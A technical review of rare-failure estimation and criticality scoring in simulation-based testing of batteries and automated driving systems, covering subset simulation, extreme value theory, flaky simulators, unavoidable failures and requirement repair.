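*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) ran the method 100 times on this function, and the estimates formed two clusters. They were far too low when the search lost the main branch and tended to be too high when it did not. The high estimates make sense, because a single surviving sample already gives the branch about twice its proper share. The paper proposes a version of the method that divides into branches. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to handle failure sets with several separate parts.

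The search can also miss a failure region by chance alone. In another of Breitung's examples, four equally likely failure regions lie symmetrically around the origin. Only 9 of 50 attempts found all four; 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung warns that this may make the probability estimate too low. In a perfectly symmetrical case the effect should be small, because the same share of samples reaches the next level in every region, but engineers would still overlook a way in which the system fails.

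### Rewriting the score without changing the failures

A further example of Breitung's keeps the failure set fixed and changes only the formula. A system fails if u₁ is above 5 or u₂ is below −4. The obvious score is the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, and with it subset simulation gives the correct estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000. Breitung then replaced 4 + u₂ with a logistic curve that crosses zero at the same place:

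1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5

Breitung reports that the search now moved towards u₁ = 5 and that the estimate fell to 2.9 in 10 million.

The printed formula does not quite support this. Its logistic part never exceeds 0.5, while 5 − u₁ stays above 0.5 until u₁ reaches 4.5, so the ranking correctly follows u₂ almost everywhere. Multiplying the logistic part by 20 produces the effect that Breitung describes. At the origin the logistic part is then about 10 and 5 − u₁ is 5, so the ranking follows u₁. The first level consists almost entirely of points with u₁ above 1.28, and the first 500 samples include, on average, fewer than 0.1 points from the branch that causes nearly all failures. The factor of 20 can change the estimate a hundredfold even though it changes no verdict.

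The same could happen with the battery, since the floor and fatal values determine how charging time ranks against temperature. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues re-examine how subset simulation is affected by whether engineers write a component's score in linear, exponential or scaled form, and they propose an improvement. Breitung is more critical and recommends subset simulation only where engineers can check the result by some other means. One such check is to search directly for the nearest failing points, but that search also has to start from several places to find them all.

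*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (Wagner, Marelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can recover a missed branch. The method divides the input space into regions and fits a polynomial approximation of the score in each. It normally refines the region that adds most to the uncertainty of the estimated failure probability. When that estimate has hardly changed over three iterations, it instead refines the region with the most probability, even if the approximation predicts no failures there.

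Wagner and colleagues tested the method 50 times on Breitung's two-branch function. Most runs followed the wrong branch at first and underestimated the failure probability, then returned to the main branch. The run they report in detail estimated 3.16 in 100,000 after 480 evaluations, while the reference value of 3.2 in 100,000 had taken 100 million. They acknowledge that the method can stop before it has found every failure region. They also found a small but persistent underestimate in a problem with 869 inputs, probably because the method sometimes cuts off undiscovered pieces of a failure region and treats them as safe.

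### From near misses to collisions

Some methods use the size of the scores as well as their order. Åsljung used *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that engineers first applied to rare loads on structures, to estimate how often cars collide from recordings that contain near misses but no collisions. The standard example is sea wall design, where engineers use decades of tide records to estimate how often the water will rise above the highest level recorded.

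For cars, the method needs a threat metric with a definite value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable. One of them is the *brake threat number*, the braking that a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it can achieve. At 1, the brakes can only just prevent the collision. Analysts keep all encounters above a high cut-off t, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them, and read off the probability of exceeding the collision value x:

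P = ζ · (1 + ξ(x − t)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of encounters above the cut-off, σ sets how quickly encounters become rarer beyond it, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. Suppose that 1% of encounters exceed a brake threat number of 0.5 and that σ is 0.1. The estimated collision probability per encounter is then 1 in 100,000 if ξ = −0.1, 7 in 100,000 if ξ is practically zero, and 17 in 100,000 if ξ = 0.1. Small differences in the fitted shape change the estimate greatly because the formula extends the curve far beyond the data.

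Rescaling the metric also changes the result when a curve is fitted to its values. Squaring the brake threat number keeps all encounters in the same order and leaves the collision value at 1. But if the frequency of the original values falls off exponentially, a curve fitted to the squared values just above the cut-off gives a collision probability of 10 in 100,000 instead of 7 in 100,000. Subset simulation would treat both versions the same.

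The choice between metrics matters more than such rescaling. A car closing on an obstacle at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds, as does one closing at 5 metres per second from 10 metres. To avoid a collision, the faster car has to brake at 5 metres per second squared and the slower one at only 1.25. If both can brake at up to 10, their brake threat numbers are 0.5 and 0.125. Time-to-collision measures how close a car is to impact, while the brake threat number measures how close it is to the point where braking can no longer prevent it.

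Åsljung and co-authors compared the two types of metric on recordings of human drivers and got clearly different estimates of collision frequency. The type tied to the point of no return gave the more credible estimates, first on a small set of recordings and then on a larger field test. The researchers also compared its results over 250,000 kilometres with crash statistics, and the outcome depended on how they fitted the curve. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. That is plausible, but because the explanation came after the comparison, the agreement with the statistics is weaker evidence for the method.

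In a separate simulation study, Åsljung used threat metrics to guide subset simulation of a cruise control system as other cars cut in. All the metrics gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate, and those tied to an unavoidable failure were slightly more accurate. This is consistent with subset simulation depending mainly on how a metric ranks the simulated runs, whereas extreme value theory depends on the metric's actual values.

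Extrapolation also assumes that collisions are a more extreme version of the recorded near misses. Breitung shows how such an assumption can fail, using an input that follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond. Subset simulation started from the ordinary range and moved away from the most likely failures, because samples from that range do not reveal the heavier tail.

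### Why a guided search does not give a probability

When Grujic and colleagues searched the battery's test space with Deterministic Optimistic Optimization, up to 99.6% of the runs hit critical points, compared with 0.7% for random sampling. Reading the higher figure as a failure probability would overstate that probability by a factor of about 135. The search chooses points because they score high, so the share of critical runs measures how well the search works. Grujic and colleagues note this bias and leave correcting it to future work.

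Even 0.7% is not the probability that a customer's charge will fail, because it was calculated as if all combinations of temperature and current were equally common. Every simulated charge also started with an empty battery, which the study calls the worst case and probably an unlikely one.

If a search draws its points at random with known probabilities, testers can correct the bias by weighting each run, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose a hot corner makes up 1% of real use and testers place half of 4,000 runs there. Each run in the corner has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each run elsewhere has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 1,000 runs in the corner fail and none fail elsewhere, the raw failure rate is 25%, but the corrected estimate is 1,000 × 0.02/4,000 = 0.5%. One failure outside the corner would add as much to the estimate as 99 failures inside it.

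Deterministic Optimistic Optimization has no such weights, because it makes each choice from the earlier scores, without random sampling. Testers could instead add up the probability of every cell whose centre is critical. This might work fairly well with two parameters, although the search leaves large, unexplored cells along the edge of the critical region, where the result at a cell's centre is the least reliable guide to the rest of the cell. As the number of parameters grows, an accurate estimate soon requires too many cells. Zuev mentions reliability problems with about a thousand inputs.

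Weighting the samples does not ensure an accurate estimate if the search rarely samples the most common failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried an importance sampler in which a neural network learned, over ten stages, to produce sensor errors that lead to violations. For the rule against obstructing traffic, the sampler found more violations at later stages, but its estimate of their probability kept falling. The final estimate averaged about 4 in a billion billion, when the true figure was 0.36%, because the network had learned to produce a few extremely unlikely failures and hardly sampled the common ones.

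In the survey of driving-scenario research by Zhong and colleagues, most methods aim to find a first critical scenario, as many as possible, or the most severe ones. Only a few estimate how often critical scenarios occur.

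## When a high score is not a real danger, and a low one is

A run can score 1 on a well-calibrated scale, with a separate oracle confirming the violation, and still reveal no fault that engineers need to fix. The failure may have been unavoidable for any system, may do little harm, or may disappear when testers repeat the run. A low score can also mislead, most often because nobody wrote down the requirement that the system broke.

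### Failures that nothing could have prevented

In the emergency-brake example, a car that approaches at 20 metres per second on a grip of 0.3 hits the obstacle, because it needs 68 metres to stop and the brake engages only 65 metres away. If the sensors could have detected the obstacle at 100 metres, the brake engaged too late and the system has a fault. If a bend hid the obstacle until the car was 65 metres away, no brake could have stopped the car in time. A κ based on the stopping distance is the same in both cases.

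A search for high scores tends to move towards scenarios where the tested car cannot avoid a crash, because crashes are easiest to produce there. Li and colleagues call it *false rejection* when a system fails a test that it could not have passed. They collected figures from earlier studies on how many simulated accidents were not the tested car's fault.

| How the test method controlled the other vehicles | Accidents | Not the tested car's fault |
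|---|---|---|
| Constant speed from random starting positions | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, where they react to the tested car | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz, where they follow fixed paths | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, with random starting states | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

These shares overstate the number of unavoidable failures, because a driver can often avoid an accident that would have been someone else's fault. The human drivers avoided a collision in all 99 severe cut-ins from German motorways. Li and colleagues nevertheless want other vehicles to obey the traffic rules, so that a tested car is never blamed for a crash with someone who ran a stop sign. But Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis*, ask that a simulator be able to include road users who break the rules. Real traffic contains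 such people, so including them seems better for a safety test, provided that testers sort failures by whether the car could have avoided them and not by who was to blame.

Li and colleagues propose ranking the difficulty of tests by how few safe manoeuvres they leave, which separates real danger from misleading scores. The hardest fair test is the last one in which a safe manoeuvre remains. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 18 metres from a junction, where a lorry with right of way is about to block the road. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and would need 18.75 metres to stop, so it can avoid a collision only by crossing first. It has to travel 23 metres to get clear.

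| Lorry arrives after | Average speeds that get the car across in time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 7.7 to 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 11.5 to 15 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 14.4 to 15 m/s |
| 1.5 s | none |

The table doesn't account for swerving or acceleration. The limit is 1.53 seconds. A search that only rewards small distances would miss it. Li and colleagues can calculate such limits because they only consider short encounters in which the tested car has to give way. The other vehicle then doesn't need to react to the tested car, so the testers can fix its movement in advance.

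For situations without such a simple structure, Tulpule, Chen and Vaidya (2022), in *Criticality Assessment of Simulation-Based AV/ADAS Test Scenarios*, replace the tested system with the best possible driver. They calculate the optimal control for the manoeuvre and then the probability that even this driver crashes if the model parameters and control actions vary slightly. In an *over-critical* scenario a crash is unavoidable, and in an *under-critical* one the car may not have to do anything to avoid it. Only the scenarios in between test the system. The classification is the same for every controller, unlike κ. A high κ in an over-critical scenario is no evidence of a defect, but in an under-critical one it means that the system caused a crash it might have avoided by doing nothing.

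Testers can apply the same idea to individual runs by repeating each critical run with a reference controller and setting aside those in which it also fails. But a mediocre reference controller would fail in some runs where a better one could have avoided the crash, and Li and colleagues note that finding a safe manoeuvre can be as hard as designing an autopilot. It is therefore safer to label the runs in which the reference fails "unavoidable for this reference" than to delete them.

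### Passing by luck

Li and colleagues also describe *false acceptance*, in which a system passes without having dealt with any difficulty. In their example, a car merges onto a main road where another car is approaching at the same speed. Each occupies the merge area from 5 metres before the merge point to 5 metres after it. At constant speed, they collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by at most 10 metres. If testers draw both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores all other traffic passes 81% of the tests. In many of these, the cars stay a comfortable distance apart, so κ is low.

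To check a pass, testers repeat the run, as they do for unavoidable failures, but with a car that keeps its initial speed whatever happens. If that car also passes, the original pass is little evidence that the system can handle a conflict. This check is broader than looking for vacuous runs, because a run can include another car and trigger the requirement without posing any danger.

### How far over the limit, and how much harm

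Suppose two cars each brake 3 metres too late for an obstacle, one on snow with a grip μ of 0.3 and the other on dry asphalt with a grip of 0.9. The speed at impact is √(2μg · 3 m), which is 4.2 metres per second on snow and 7.3 on asphalt. If the cars have the same mass, the collision on asphalt involves three times as much energy, but a score based on the missing distance is the same for both. Changing the curve of the score doesn't help, because harm depends on impact speed, which the score leaves out.

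Counting the critical runs doesn't measure harm either. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 scenarios generated by one tool, DoppelTest, ended in accidents, but that these included just four distinct test cases. The rest differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove.

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured when a driving model begins to fail separately from how badly it fails. They tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter neural network that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a sentence explaining it, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. They disturbed each of 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways: four levels of random pixel noise, darker and brighter images, and two densities of fog. This gave 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance.

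For each type of driving situation, the noise threshold was the highest tested level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. With all situations pooled, the threshold was 50. Severity was measured as the distance between the path planned from clean images and the path planned from disturbed ones. The analysis concentrated on the 5,443 pairs in which the disturbance changed the model's explanation, because the paths in these pairs deviated about five times as far as in the other pairs. Statistical clustering sorted the deviations into six bands, with averages from 5 metres in the lowest to 76 and 124 metres in the top two.

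| Situation | Noise threshold | Pairs with a changed explanation | Of these, in the top two bands | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 450 of 1,704 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 1,501 of 3,800 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 512 of 1,416 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 70 | 88 of 320 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 981 of 2,752 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
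| Stop signal | 70 | 602 of 2,416 | 11.8% | 2.9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. At stop signals, the model tolerated the highest noise level in the experiment, yet four times as many of its changed plans were severely wrong as in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain that a traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, but if the model misjudges the light, the car goes instead of stopping. Lane keeping degrades at lower noise levels and in small steps.

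The counts only partly support their account, which implies that failures at stop signals and intersections are rare. The explanation changed in 25% of the pairs at stop signals and 36% of those at intersections, compared with 26% in lane keeping. The difference in thresholds is also uncertain. When the researchers redrew their sample of clips 10,000 times, the threshold for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the draws. The difference in severity is better supported, though "severe" here means a large change of plan. The model planned paths for recorded clips but never drove them, so nobody knows which plans would have ended in a collision.

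Similar averages can hide different rates of severe failure. Among the changed pairs, the strongest noise and the brighter images caused average deviations of 23.3 and 21.0 metres, but 7.5% of the deviations under noise were in the top two bands, compared with 4.9% under brightening. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose two entries for each situation, a threshold and a rate of severe failures, with a separate limit for each. Testers who use a criticality function can also use two measures, with κ and its threshold to identify a violation and a second number, such as the speed at impact, to grade the harm.

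### Verdicts that change when the run is repeated

The battery model gives the same score every time, but suppose that it had some random variation, so that repeated runs at one point scattered around their average score with a standard deviation of 0.02, or 1.4 °C on the recalibrated scale. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.8 gives these results:

| Average score | Peak temperature compared with the limit | Chance that one run counts as critical | Chance that ten runs give both verdicts |
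|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.5 °C below | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.79 | 0.7 °C below | 31% | 98% |
| 0.81 | 0.7 °C above | 69% | 98% |
| 0.85 | 3.5 °C above | 99.4% | 6% |

The errors don't cancel out, because more points usually lie just below the threshold than just above it. If 100 points each have an average score of 0.79 and 10 each have an average of 0.81, about 31 of the first group count as critical and about 3 of the second group pass. The testers then count 38 critical runs when there should be 10. A search makes this worse by keeping the highest scores it finds, some of which are high only by chance.

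Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often a test's verdict changes when the test is repeated. They call a test *soft flaky* if its score varies between repetitions and *hard flaky* if its verdict does. They ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system. With the BeamNG simulator's built-in driver, 74% of the tests passed the check on distance to other vehicles in some runs and failed it in others. When the same driver only had to stay in lane on an empty road, 1% of the tests had mixed verdicts.

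In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 scenarios ten times in CARLA. The number of violations changed between repetitions in 96 of them (43.6%). This count includes scenarios whose verdict stayed the same, such as one with one collision in some runs and two in others. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

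In all 220 scenarios of the CARLA study, two runs of the same test diverged, and in 217 they did so within the first three observations the simulator sent to the car. Much of the variation might therefore disappear if the simulator always started a scenario in exactly the same state.

Until then, testers need a rule for combining repeated runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and leaves them out of its dataset. Excluding flaky tests is convenient but risky. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. The other 39 showed unstable driving or small differences in ordinary traffic, which are the cases a safety test should examine.

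The opposite rule is to fail a test if any repetition fails. With this rule, Amini and colleagues found 611 lane-keeping failures for CARLA's built-in driver instead of 203, using ten times as much simulation. The rule is cautious, but it also makes the requirement stricter. In the battery example, the highest of ten scores is on average 0.03 above the mean, which is like lowering the temperature limit by about 2 °C, and the effect grows with the number of repetitions. A team that repeats each test five times and a team that repeats it fifty times would therefore apply different requirements without noticing.

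Testers can avoid this with a rule based on the share of failing runs, such as failing a point if the system violates the requirement there in more than 5% of repetitions. Checking such a rule takes many runs. At 95% confidence, ten passes in a row rule out only failure rates above 26%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 passes. Testers can save runs by repeating only the points whose scores lie near the threshold. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers' F1-scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were between 82% and 96%.

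Engineers can often make a failure that occurs only in some runs more repeatable by shortening the test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* describes a method that removes parts of a test, such as most of the passengers in a simulated day of lift traffic, and checks statistically whether the same failure still occurs. The shortened tests frequently reproduced the failure more often than the originals did, because shortening them also removed events that added irrelevant randomness.

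### Simulators that disagree

Repeating a test doesn't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, the same lane-keeping system drives the same 70-metre, three-bend road in three simulators. It stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG.

The researchers built a search that runs every test in two simulators at once. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre line, and by similar amounts, in both. A run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres. They checked a selection of the failures by rerunning each one five times in a third simulator, and accepted a failure as valid only if all five runs failed. They compared their search with one that uses a single simulator and with an earlier method that runs a separate search in each of two simulators and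 then exchanges the tests.

| Search method | Selected failures that proved valid |
|---|---|
| Two simulators at once | 70% |
| Two separate searches, combined afterwards | 65% |
| One simulator | 47% |

Part of the gap between the first and last rows comes from how failures were validated. Failures from the joint search had already occurred in two simulators and needed confirmation in only one more, whereas failures from a single simulator needed confirmation in both of the others. The single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total than the joint search, and some found about as many valid ones. Individual results also differed widely from the averages. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99% of the failures were valid for one driving system and 25% for another, so testers can't choose one pair and rely on it for every driving system.

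Agreement between simulators helps in deciding which failures to investigate first, but it is not a good reason to discard the rest. If only one of three simulators models tyre grip correctly on a sharp bend, a failure that the other two don't reproduce may be real. Simulators that share a simplification can also all agree on a wrong result. Only measurements on a real vehicle can settle such cases, and a few taken where the simulators disagree most would be more informative than many chosen at random.

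### Requirements that are wrong

Sometimes a run violates a requirement because the requirement is at fault rather than the system, for instance when the requirement dates from an earlier version of the product. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* presents a method that takes a requirement and a set of recorded runs, at least one of which violates it, and searches for a similar requirement that all the runs satisfy.

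In the paper's example, the engine speed must stay at or below 4,650 revolutions per minute whenever throttle and brake are within their normal ranges, but in one run it reaches 4,765. One repair to the requirement raises the limit to 4,800. Another keeps the limit but suspends it once the throttle has been above 96.3% for 2.56 seconds. Both make the recorded run compliant, but the second does so by exempting the dangerous situation. A car at sustained full throttle could then reach any engine speed without a violation.

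Besides checking whether the runs satisfy each repair, the researchers therefore prefer repairs that stay close to the original wording, still apply during the recorded runs, and remain informative. A limit of 46,500 would not be informative. They tested seven versions of the method on 12 requirements from six systems and report that it produced correct and useful repairs.

"Correct" here means that the recorded runs satisfy the new requirement, so any limit above the highest recorded value is correct. If the engine is in fact damaged at 4,700 revolutions, the new requirement passes runs that the old one correctly failed. The method assumes that engineers have already established that the old requirement is wrong, which they can only do with evidence from outside the test, such as the engine maker's data.

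Repairing a limit also changes the criticality function. With a floor value of 0 and a threshold of 0.8, the calibration rule gives a fatal value of 5,812.5 for the old limit and 6,000 for the new one. The same run scores 0.82 before the repair and 0.79 after it, so comparing the two scores would suggest an improvement even though the system has not changed. Testers can prevent this by rescoring the stored measurements of old runs with the new formula and separately listing every run whose verdict changed.

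### Hazards that no requirement mentions

Repair methods start from an existing requirement, so they cannot supply a missing one. The battery system has an upper temperature limit but no lower one. Charging below freezing damages many types of lithium-ion cell because metallic lithium builds up inside them. If a simulated battery cooled to −3 °C while charging, its temperature score would still be 0.36, which is the score of its starting temperature and the lowest in the test space. A search for high scores would avoid these runs, and testers who saw them would think they were the safest.

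Driving tests have a similar gap. Li and colleagues point out that an autopilot can meet safety requirements simply by not moving, and that one that always yields at an empty junction would pass a safety test. A κ based on distances would give such an autopilot excellent scores. Many test methods also check no traffic rules, or only simple ones such as stopping at red lights, partly because simulators such as CARLA don't readily provide the information needed to judge who has priority. Amini and colleagues close part of the gap by requiring the car to reach its destination within the simulated time, in addition to three requirements on lanes and distances.

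Searching for low scores can help engineers find what a criticality formula leaves out. Neurohr and colleagues start with a list of circumstances that people associate with danger, such as a blocked view. For each one, they propose finding simulated scenarios where the circumstance is present but the criticality metric is low, and then working out why. In their example, something blocks the car's view of a vehicle in the opposite lane, but both keep to their own paths. The blocked view was harmless, so they narrow the description to hidden objects that might cross the car's path. If an engineer instead inspects a low-scoring run and considers it dangerous, the score lacks a component. In the battery example, "frost" would be on any sensible list of circumstances, and inspecting the first cold run would expose the missing limit.

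A list of hazards depends on the engineers' knowledge, and nobody can show that it is complete. The other way to identify hazards is from incidents in real use. Testers can recreate each incident in the simulator and check whether κ reaches the threshold. If κ stays below the threshold, either the simulation or the set of requirements is deficient.

### What to record so that others can check a score

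A value such as κ = 0.83 is meaningless without the choices behind it. Neurohr and colleagues point out that metrics often have free parameters that someone has to tune for each application, and that most applications also need a target value. For the battery function with the recalibrated temperature score, a sufficient record fits into one table:

| What to record | Entry for the battery |
|---|---|
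| Requirements, with their source | Charge within 7.2 h; at most 51 °C; no lower temperature limit |
| Floor and fatal values, with the reason for each | 0 and 9 h; −5 and 65 °C; fatal values from the calibration rule, not from damage data |
| How a run becomes one number | Highest score during the run; a charge unfinished after 9 h scores 1 |
| Aggregation rule | Maximum of the two component scores |
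| Threshold | 0.8, chosen to leave room for grading violations |
| Verdict rule | Separate oracle; a run fails if it exceeds a limit, and a value equal to the limit passes |
| Simulator and repetitions | Version, one-second data exchange, battery at 20 °C and empty at the start; one run per point, since the model is deterministic |
| Test space | −5 to 40 °C ambient temperature; 10 to 100 A |

If the simulator has random variation, the verdict rule must also state how many times the testers repeat each run and how many failures they allow. For driving tests, the record must include the reference controller used to separate avoidable from unavoidable failures and the assumptions about how other road users behave.

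The measurements of each run are as important as the formulas. For the battery study, the charging time and peak temperature of each run would have been enough to remove the false alarms from the count without repeating any simulations.
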